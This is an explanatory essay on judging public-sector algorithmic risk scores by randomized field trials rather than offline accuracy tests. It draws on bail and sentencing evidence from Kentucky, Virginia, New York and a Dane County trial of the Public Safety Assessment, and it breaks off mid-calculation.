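# Randomized field trials as evidence for deploying AI in public decisions

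## What a field trial measures that a test on past data cannot

Courts, police forces, welfare agencies and health services use algorithms to advise on decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where to send a patrol, which family to visit and which patient to call back. Two kinds of test can supply evidence about such a tool. An offline benchmark compares the tool's predictions or answers with stored data or written cases, and no real decision is at stake. A field trial uses the tool on real cases and compares the results with those of a group that does not have it. The field trial is a randomized controlled trial (RCT) if the tool is assigned at random, and a quasi-experiment if researchers rely instead on a rule change, a cut-off or a staggered start.

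Tests on past data are far more common than field trials. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers benchmark most AI systems used in public decisions for predictive accuracy, and that accurate systems have sometimes failed to improve people's health, schooling or job prospects.

### A bail decision and its benchmark

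After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Judges can also set money bail or order supervision, but the main difficulty is choosing between release and detention. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this choice depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, and that judges make it millions of times a year. A risk score is a number that ranks people or places by the predicted chance of a bad event, here a missed court date or a new arrest. More than 60% of the US population lives in places that use such scores before trial, according to Liu and colleagues.

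To benchmark a score, a developer calculates the score each defendant in a set of past cases would have received and compares it with what the defendant went on to do. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of defendants who missed court whom the score flags against the share of those who appeared whom it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a simpler interpretation, in which many pairs are drawn at random, each with one defendant who missed court and one who appeared, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the one who missed court has the higher score. An AUC of 0.70 means 70 pairs in 100, while coin tosses would give 0.50 and a perfect ranking 1.

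The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show how high a defendant's risk should be before a judge orders detention. Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that a doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know only whether the probability of illness is above or below a threshold, which depends on how good or bad each result would be for the patient. If we apply this to bail and assume that detention always prevents the harm, the threshold is how bad a detention is divided by how bad the harm is. If a community regards the harm as ten times as bad as the detention, the threshold is 10%. A new model that distinguished more finely among defendants with risks between 30% and 60% would have a higher AUC but would not improve any decisions, because all of those defendants are above the threshold.

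A test on past data can still rule out a tool without a field trial. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues recount that when outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

### Selective labels

The stored data on bail also lack outcomes for defendants whom a judge kept in jail, because they could not miss court or commit a crime in the community. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The table shows it for 1,000 invented defendants, sorted by what the judge did and what a new tool would have advised.

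| Judge's decision | Tool's advice | Defendants | Missed court or rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Release | 600 | 90 |
| Released | Detain | 100 | 35 |
| Detained | Release | 120 | Unknown |
| Detained | Detain | 180 | Unknown |

Where the tool is stricter than the judge, its effect can be calculated from past data. Detaining those 100 people would have prevented 35 bad outcomes and jailed 65 people who caused none. Where the tool is more lenient, the data don't include the outcomes needed, because the judge detained the people the tool would have released. If the tool had decided every case, it would have released 720 people, with between 90 and 210 bad outcomes among them, compared with 125 among the 700 people the judge released. The tool could therefore be clearly better than the judge or much worse, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range. D'Amour (2025),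 in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same asymmetry at a small-loans company, where repayment data existed only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes a similar problem in child protection, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the referrals they chose to investigate.

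Filling in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records works only if the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the record. But judges also read police statements and watch the defendant in court. A judge may have released one man and detained another with the same age and convictions because the second had just threatened a witness. The problem remains open, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers when the judge has such extra information. Its exact answers depend on assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, the missing outcomes resemble the visible ones.

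### From a prediction to a result

Suppose the gap were filled and the tool's predictions were excellent. Three things must still happen before anyone is better off. The judge has to use the tool, the tool has to change some decisions, and the changed decisions have to change outcomes. The last two combine in a formula:

**effect on outcomes = share of decisions changed × average effect of a changed decision**

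If the tool leads judges to decide 100 of 1,000 cases differently, and each changed decision lowers the chance of harm by 5 percentage points on average, the result is 100 × 0.05, or 5 fewer harms, a fall of half a percentage point across all the cases. This calculation doesn't use the tool's AUC. A more accurate tool may change more decisions or make each change more beneficial, but if judges distrust it and change only 20 decisions, it prevents one harm at the same average effect. Liu and colleagues note that even a perfect predictor changes nothing if its users ignore it. They cite a pilot in an employment service that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking job programmes, which the caseworkers largely disregarded. A weak predictor could still do some good by making decisions more consistent.

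The average in the formula can also combine opposite effects. Those 100 changed decisions might include 60 new detentions, which prevent 12 harms, and 40 new releases, which allow 7. The net effect is again 5 fewer harms, but 20 more people are in jail. A trial of a bail tool therefore has to count detentions as well as crimes.

Past data are little help in predicting what share of decisions will change. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which showing the judge a risk score's recommendation raised agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points. Judges' responses also depend on more than the information in the score. Albright (2024) explains the influence of recommendations on bail decisions by arguing that a recommendation may protect a judge from blame if a release goes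 wrong.

The formula assumes that the tool affects people only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this assumption single-blinding. It fails if, for example, a judge tells a defendant about a high score and this changes the defendant's behavior.

Checking a model's accuracy again after launch does not replace measuring outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms some of them. For example, if a score marks certain patients as unlikely to survive, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped. When those patients die, their deaths count as correct predictions. The paper also shows that a model whose predicted probabilities match the observed rates both before and after deployment has been useless for decisions, because its use did not change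 outcomes.

Many evaluations report only process measures, such as the quality of notes or how often staff followed advice. These measures describe how work was done and help explain a result, but they cannot replace evidence of what happened to the people affected.

### How random assignment fills the gap

Every defendant has two potential outcomes, one if the judge has the tool and one if the judge does not. The tool's effect on that defendant is the difference between them, and nobody can observe both. A trial can still estimate the average effect. If a coin toss or the last digit of a case number decides which cases get the tool, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, in unrecorded respects as well as recorded ones. The cases without the tool form the control group, and their average outcome estimates what the average would have been in the other cases without the tool.

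Random assignment also reduces the problem of selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a trial can measure the difference in error rates between a judge alone and a judge with the tool, even though neither error rate can be observed. Apart from chance differences, two randomly assigned groups of equal size contain the same number of people who would offend if released. Suppose that, compared with the judge-alone group, the tool group has 10 fewer released defendants who offend and 30 more defendants who are detained. Then, on balance, 10 of the extra detentions fell on people who would have offended and 20 on people who would not. For a tool deciding without a judge, the same trial gives only a range.

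Randomization does not repair a poor yardstick. A trial that counts rearrests measures police activity along with crime, just as a benchmark does.

*Intention to treat* analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the tool was used. Suppose a judge opens the score only in hard cases. Comparing those cases with the whole control group, which includes both easy and hard cases, would make the tool look harmful. Intention to treat avoids this error, but the apparent effect is smaller when the tool is seldom used. The smaller figure is usually the relevant one for an agency that can supply a tool but cannot make people rely on it.

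*Cluster randomization* assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. It suits tools that clinicians learn from, because a clinician who treated both groups would also use what they learned on control patients. But patients of the same clinician resemble each other, so 2,000 patients assigned in clusters provide less information than 2,000 assigned individually.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. If a trial had two groups of 1,000 defendants, with 250 harms in the control group and 245 in the tool group, the harm rate would be half a percentage point lower in the tool group, as in the earlier example. The interval would run from roughly 4.3 points lower to 3.3 points higher. That result is compatible with a tool that has no effect, one that increases harm, and one that prevents about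 a sixth of all harms.

An interval that includes zero does not prove that a treatment has no effect, though readers often take it that way. Manski's example is an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir against COVID-19. Of 99 patients given the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, against 25 of 100 on standard care. The interval for the difference in death rates ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher, and the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski regards the figures as suggestive evidence in the drugs' favour, and objects to putting the whole burden of proof on a new treatment when the old one has no good record. That objection is weaker for a tool that may send people to jail, but in both cases the ends of the interval give more information than the word "significant".

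A trial usually names one primary outcome in advance as its main test, and preregistration puts that choice on a dated public record.

### Three designs without a coin toss

Agencies often introduce a tool everywhere at once, or because a law requires it, and leave researchers to find a comparison afterwards. Any comparison the researchers choose then has to rely on an assumption instead of random assignment.

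A cut-off design compares cases on either side of a threshold in the tool's score. If the tool recommends release up to a score of 10 and not above, defendants at 10 and 11 are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a jump in outcomes between them is probably an effect of the recommendation. This assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that nobody can move a score across it. If a clerk lowers an 11 to a 10 for sympathetic defendants, the comparison is no longer valid. Even a valid result applies only to cases near the threshold.

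In a before-and-after design with a comparison group, researchers compare the change in a place that adopted the tool with the change in a place that did not. If detention falls from 40% to 30% in one county and from 40% to 36% in its neighbour, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 points rather than 10. This estimate assumes that, without the tool, detention would have changed by the same amount in both counties. That assumption is doubtful in criminal justice because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the adoption of risk scores often coincides with the arrival of new prosecutors and wider reforms with the same aim.

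When no comparison place exists, researchers may have to rely on an interrupted time series. They measure one place many times before and after the tool's start date, extend the earlier trend, and estimate the effect as the difference between the later measurements and that trend. They must assume that the trend would have continued without the tool and that nothing else affected the outcome at about the same time. Comparing one measurement from before the start date with one from after is weaker still, because it cannot distinguish the tool's effect from a trend already under way.

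### Risk is not the same as benefit

Even a tool that overcomes all these problems may select the wrong people. A risk score estimates how likely a bad event is if nobody intervenes, but an agency deciding whom to help needs to know how much its help would lower that likelihood. A homeless defendant without a phone may have a 60% chance of missing court, and a text reminder would barely change it. Another defendant may have a 30% chance because he forgets dates, and a reminder would halve it. A court that ranks defendants by risk would send the reminder to the first, even though it would help the second more.

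Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured the effect of texts and emails reminding students to renew their financial aid applications, using two randomized trials with more than 53,000 New York college students. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if only some students could be reminded. Choosing the students least likely to file did very poorly. The largest gains came from students whose likelihood of filing was in the middle of the range. In one year of the experiment, reminding the best-chosen half would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

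Risk can be a useful guide to whom to help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by risk tends to beat choosing at random. Choosing by estimated benefit did even better, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping those at high risk, but many datasets have too little information to estimate benefit well. In an advertising example in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), a model that predicted who would buy identified persuadable customers better than a model of persuasion did, because the same traits made people likely to buy and easy to persuade. Whether risk can stand in for benefit varies by intervention, and finding out requires comparing similar people with and without the help.

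In bail decisions, whether a high risk score predicts a large benefit depends on the intervention. Detention stops nearly anyone from missing court while it lasts, so it prevents the most missed appearances among the riskiest defendants. Some courts use the same scores to choose defendants for supervised release, which can range from counselling to an ankle monitor. Liu and colleagues report mixed evidence that supervised release helps, and closer surveillance can itself lead to more violations of the release conditions, so a high score is not evidence that supervision will help.

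## Risk scores required by law in Kentucky and Virginia courts

Much of the optimism about risk scores in court is based on a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train and test a model that predicts missed court dates, the only risk that state law allowed bail judges to consider. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. The researchers calculated that detaining people strictly in order of predicted risk could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42% without more missed dates.

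Because of selective labels, the researchers had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants from released defendants with similar records. To avoid this problem, they added a comparison between judges. New York cases go, in effect, to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose behavior is on record, and asked which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing additional defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

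This second comparison is strong evidence that judges could have prevented more missed court dates by ranking defendants differently, but it covers only extra detentions. The projected 42% cut in jailing also requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so it still depends on the filled-in outcomes, although the researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges knew. The projection also assumes that the model makes the decisions, while Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged that courts would use it as an aid and that judges might not follow it. Kentucky and Virginia had by then given their judges simpler risk scores, and researchers could examine how the judges responded to them.

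### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky courts had used some form of pretrial score since the 1970s, but not consistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The score came from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, worth up to 24 points, and anything below 14 counted as low or moderate risk. A court officer told the judge the risk level by phone, and the judge decided within minutes. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

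About 90% of cases fell below the threshold, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only about 32%, so the legislature was using the score to ask for more leniency overall. The New York simulation instead held either jailing or missed court dates constant and changed who went to jail.

Stevenson evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using an interrupted time series and records of more than one million criminal cases. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but the share of defendants who left jail rose much less. According to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Release without money bail can rise this much more than the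 overall release rate because some defendants would otherwise have paid bail and left jail anyway.

The small gain in the release rate faded, and within a couple of years the rate was lower than before the reform. The change in bail terms lasted longer, but more than half of it had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reported. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37%, overriding the recommendation about two times in three.

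Missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose, as one might expect when more people await trial at home. Kentucky therefore did not get the improvement without a tradeoff that the simulation had projected. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends.

The time series does not isolate the law's effect from those of other changes in 2011, such as Kentucky's revision of the scoring formula three months before the law took effect. The initial jump in release without money bail is stronger evidence of an effect than the later fading, since it came just as the law took effect. Projections of the pre-2011 trend become less reliable each year, and changes in the kinds of cases or in the judges could have contributed to the fading.

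### How a recommendation changes a judge's decision

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of the recommendation attached to it. From March 2011 the formula stayed constant, and judges could learn each defendant's risk level both before and after the law. The law added a recommendation only for scores below 14, so high-risk cases could serve as a comparison group. Relative to that group, release without money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

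A narrower comparison of cases close to the threshold showed the same effect. Before the law, defendants just below the threshold were already 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because judges were told their risk was "moderate" instead of "high" and partly because fewer of these defendants had an earlier felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation alone.

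Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them mandatory, in which case the score would account for part of the effect. Using a second threshold, between low and moderate risk, Albright estimated that judges had already consulted the levels in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect from 7.6 points to 6.2. Another check used people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges would hardly need a score to see that these people were low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 points.

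The evidence fits Albright's explanation that judges could shift blame to the legislature, but it would also fit judges who deferred to the legislature or preferred not to give a reason for an override. The estimates rest on only three months of data from before the law.

Across the state, the same recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The statewide gap is compatible with Stevenson's finding on race, because adjusting for regional trends removes any gap that comes from where defendants live.

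### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced its score at sentencing. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. To select them, the state's sentencing commission built a score that predicts a new felony conviction within three years. From July 2002 courts across the state used it for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", but the judge could ignore the recommendation. Alternative punishment meant probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail.

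Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison after sentencing, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges were evidently paying attention to the box. Age, race and criminal record did not jump at the cut-off, so there was no sign that officials had moved favored defendants below it.

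But the gap at the cut-off could come from leniency below it, severity above it, or both. To find the overall effect, the researchers compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, such as people convicted of assault, before and after the score was introduced. Neither the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison nor their average sentence changed, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Judges apparently treated the absence of a tick as advice too. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

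Moving prison time from low scorers to high scorers should reduce crime if judges learn something new from the score. The researchers found no robust evidence of a reduction. In their main analysis, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, while other measures and follow-up periods mostly showed no clear change.

Eligible and ineligible cases followed similar trends in the years before 2002, which supports the comparison but does not prove it valid. Officials completed the score for only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible, so the averages understate its effect where courts used it. However, reoffending did not fall even among the half of judges who responded most to the cut-off.

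Judges followed the recommendation to divert in 44% of cases and seemed to use the score less over time. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered it. One judge interviewed by other researchers compared consulting the scores to going to psychics.

Virginia used a separate score for sex offenses, which had the opposite of its intended effect. Judges could give longer sentences when the score was high, but were never advised to give shorter ones because of it. After the score was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac's preferred explanation, which resembles Albright's, is that a low score helped judges justify leniency that would otherwise have been politically dangerous. Several judges gave them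 the same explanation.

### Leniency to young defendants

Judges' overrides in Virginia tended to favor young defendants, women and people without jobs. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, more than the 9 points for five or more adult terms of incarceration. But among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, judges diverted those under 23 more often than older ones, by 6 to 7 percentage points.

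Stevenson and Doleac think that most of these overrides reflect a purpose other than preventing crime. The overrides are errors if preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence, but American courts have long punished the young less severely because they regard them as less culpable, and every state has a separate system for juveniles. The researchers' own prediction of reoffending did not explain which recommendations judges rejected, so the judges did not seem to be correcting the score with better information about risk. If most overrides do reflect another purpose, simulations that count every departure from the risk ranking as a mistake overstate what a score can achieve.

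The researchers considered two other reasons why crime did not fall. Prison might have made high scorers more likely to reoffend, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The score might also have been too weak a predictor of reoffending. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although both that model and the official score could sort many defendants by risk.

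The argument about mercy is weaker for bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and following its predictions gave better results than the judges' real decisions. If judges consistently spared young people, the model's predictions would reflect that, so such leniency cannot explain the gap. Inconsistent decisions can explain it, but the test cannot distinguish inconsistency from mercy based on facts missing from the record. In later work on New York bail decisions that Courthouse News reported, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Judges can both mispredict risk and pursue aims that the score leaves out, and the balance probably differs between bail and sentencing.

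Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had followed the score strictly. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. A legislature that wanted the reduction could limit judges' ability to override the score, but with this score it would also be deciding that youth should count against a defendant.

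The evidence on race is less clear. In one version of the simulation, strict adherence raised the incarceration rate of Black defendants by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers assumed that some defendants would get short jail terms instead of probation. In practice, the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, although the data could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the most responsive judges, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

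### Separating a score from the reform around it

Some places have released more people after adopting a score. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine factors, in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county then relied less on money bail and detained a smaller share of defendants than it would have without the reforms. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas, perhaps because fewer defendants were in jail and could get out by pleading guilty. The evaluation found no evidence of more missed court dates or new charges, even though a larger share of defendants faced felony charges than before.

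These results look much closer to the New York projection than Kentucky's do. But most of the changes in release conditions came at a stage before officials had completed the score report, and MDRC concluded that the report's information could have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions. The county had also switched from an earlier risk tool, so even a perfect comparison of the two periods would not measure what a score adds to a judge's unaided decision.

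Without the record of when each step happened, the study would have looked like evidence that the score worked. A similar problem arises on a larger scale in New Jersey, where the jail population fell steeply after a comprehensive bail reform that included a score. Governors who supported the reform also appointed the state's judges, whereas Kentucky's judges had to win elections. To learn how much of such a fall the score caused, a court would have to keep the other rules the same for everyone and give judges the score in only some cases.

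## A randomized trial of a bail risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County, which includes Wisconsin's capital, Madison, ran a randomized trial of a bail risk score from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The official setting bail received a printed risk score in half of first hearings and no printout in the other half. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed the trial with the county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first known randomized trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects real decisions by criminal judges.

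A before-and-after study would have been hard to interpret because the county changed other pretrial practices around the same time. In July 2016, less than a year before it introduced the score, it shortened the wait for a first hearing from about 65 hours to 48. In 2017 and 2018 it stopped testing every released defendant for drugs and began texting defendants reminders of court dates. These changes applied to both halves of the trial, so they cannot explain a difference between the two.

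### The Public Safety Assessment

The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Mecklenburg County also used. Researchers funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures completed it in 2013, and dozens of US jurisdictions have adopted it. Its nine main factors are age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed court dates; and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It does not use race or gender.

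According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, the PSA makes three predictions, each from a different set of factors. It uses four factors to predict missed court dates and seven to predict a new arrest, and converts the points for each prediction to a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. It uses five factors to predict a new violent arrest, and converts those points only to a yes-or-no "violence flag".

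The PSA produces scores but no recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes a rule, called a decision-making framework, that turns the scores into a recommendation according to local law, policy and resources. The same defendant can therefore receive opposite recommendations in two counties, even with identical scores.

Officials in Dane County mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond pays nothing up front, while one with cash bail must deposit the money to get out of jail. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was too burdensome to use in practice, so an official who wanted to keep a defendant in jail set a high cash bail. The type of bail did not fully determine who was released, because some defendants paid their cash bail and went home, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because of an immigration hold or another case.

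### How the trial worked

A first hearing usually lasted three to seven minutes. A court official called a commissioner read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, heard briefly from a prosecutor and a public defender, and set the bond. If the case number was even, the commissioner and both lawyers also received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation; the software blocked printing for odd-numbered cases.

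A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and no official could think of a way to manipulate them. Everyone at the hearing could see the number and notice if a printout was missing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, checked the first year's 2,262 hearings and found the two groups closely matched. The average new-arrest score, for instance, was 3.59 in one group and 3.56 in the other.

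One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of hearings, both with and without the printout. He told the researchers that with experience he got better at partly guessing the score when he did not have it. Some defendants were also arrested again and could be assigned to the other group, where he might remember their records. Both problems make the two groups more alike, which would shrink any measured effect.

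Showing one person the score in only half of cases may also change how that person uses it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that judges like to be consistent and may ignore information they get only some of the time. The trial would then understate the effect of always showing the score. In their other models, the trial could overstate it, because a judge who sees more high-risk warnings, or more mistaken ones, may start to discount them. Researchers could test for these effects by giving different judges the score in different shares of their cases, but that requires many judges. Raji and Liu explored these possibilities with simulations, which do not show that any of them occurred in Dane County.

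### Different decisions, similar outcomes

The printout shifted decisions toward its recommendations. The table gives the share of defendants who received a signature bond in the trial's first year, by new-arrest score.

| New-arrest score | With printout | Without printout | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 84.5% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 86.2% | +5.8 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 79.3% | +7.7 |
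| 4 | 64.7% | 71.9% | −7.2 |
| 5 | 45.5% | 55.8% | −10.3 |
| 6 | 25.0% | 41.3% | −16.3 |

Low scorers received more lenient terms and high scorers stricter ones, so the overall share with signature bonds hardly changed (68.9% with the printout and 71.1% without it). The overall rate alone would not have shown the effect on decisions.

The printout may also have made bail amounts more uniform. Their variance was about half as large in the group with the printout, a difference that Greiner and colleagues found highly significant. But their test assumes that amounts follow a bell curve, and in this trial most defendants owed nothing and one owed $1 million. A few extreme cases could therefore account for much of the difference.

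The results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up, appeared in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less, which 30% received with the printout and 19% without it, while the share given higher bail barely changed.

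The two groups had similar outcomes. While their cases were open, 28% of defendants in the printout group had a new arrest or citation for an offense that could lead to jail, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference in new violent offenses, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. If hearings continued at the first year's pace, the trial covered about 5,650 of them. A 95% confidence interval for the printout's effect on new criminal activity would run from roughly a 1.3 percentage point decrease to a 3.3 point increase. This rules out a large reduction in crime but not a small one.

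Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. In 2019, before any results were available, a researcher asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on crime, court attendance or jail time. He answered, "I'd be astonished." A survey of users would have produced a very favorable evaluation of the tool.

Studies without random assignment have also been more favorable. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* describes one from Lucas County, Ohio, which adopted the PSA in 2015 along with other reforms. Missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new arrests from 20% to 15%. Jail bookings also fell and shifted toward more serious charges, so both the people booked and the rules differed between the two periods.

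### Weak prediction and weak bail

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why there was no effect. One is that the PSA did not sort Dane County's defendants well by risk. If high and low scorers were about equally likely to offend, shifting bail from one group to the other would not prevent offenses. Among defendants who got out of jail at some point, those with higher scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often.

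That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out defendants who were never released. Commissioners set bail more often for high scorers, so the high scorers who were released may have been less risky than the rest. The pretrial services office usually supervised defendants in the printout group at the level the framework recommended. Closer supervision of high scorers, if it worked, would have narrowed the gap further.

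The PSA predicts moderately well in other places. In Fulton County, Georgia, its AUC was 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for new arrests, where 0.50 is no better than chance. In New Jersey, 9% of released defendants with the lowest new-arrest score faced a new charge, compared with 53% of those with the highest. These results make it less likely that weak prediction is the whole explanation, though they do not prove that the PSA predicted as well in Dane County.

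The other explanation is that bail itself changed few people's behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants were deterrable, meaning they would miss court or offend with a signature bond but not with a condition such as low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision.

Nobody can observe one defendant under both decisions, so this estimate depends on assumptions that randomly assigning the printout does not guarantee. In their analysis of the first year's data, Imai and colleagues had to assume that the recorded facts included what mattered to the bail decision, although the commissioner also had the officer's account and the lawyers' statements. They also tested how much a violation of this assumption would affect the results. The 5% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

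The formula from the first section shows what such a figure would imply:

**13 percentage points more cash bail × 5% deterrable = 0.65 percentage points**

Out of 1,000 defendants with a score of 5, the printout led to cash bail for 130 more. If cash bail kept 5% of those 130 from offending or missing court, it made a difference for 6 or 7 people. A trial would need more than 70,000 defendants with this score in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small in new arrests. Across all scores, signature bonds fell by 2.2 percentage points in the first year, so the same 5% assumption gives an expected effect of about one person in 1,000.

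The calculation assumes that the extra defendants given bail were no more likely than others to be deterred by it. If the printout had singled out exactly the people bail would deter, it could have prevented up to 50 harms per 1,000 defendants, but the PSA is not designed to identify them.

Low deterrence seems the better supported explanation. It fits the small bail amounts and the lack of a detectable change in days spent in jail, since bail that people can quickly pay does not keep them in jail for long. In the first-year data on people without the printout, the rearrest rate was 30% for both those with signature bonds and those with cash bail of up to $1,000. This comparison gives no sign of a strong effect, but it is not proof, because the commissioner probably set cash bail for riskier people.

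### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

The commissioner's decisions could have improved with no change in the number of rearrests, if he set cash bail for fewer people who would not have been arrested again anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of error. A missed risk is a person who receives a signature bond and is arrested again. Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond.

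The following invented figures show how the method works. "Released" here means that the person received a signature bond.

| Per 1,000 cases | With the score | Without the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 600 | 620 | −20 |
| Released, new arrest | 200 | 190 | +10 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 190 | +10 |

The data contain 10 more missed risks with the score than without it. Cases of needless bail can't be counted, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond.

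Random assignment gives both groups, apart from chance, the same number of people who would have no new arrest if released. Call that number H. With the score, 600 of these harmless people were released, so the other H − 600 received needless bail. Without the score, H − 620 did. The difference is

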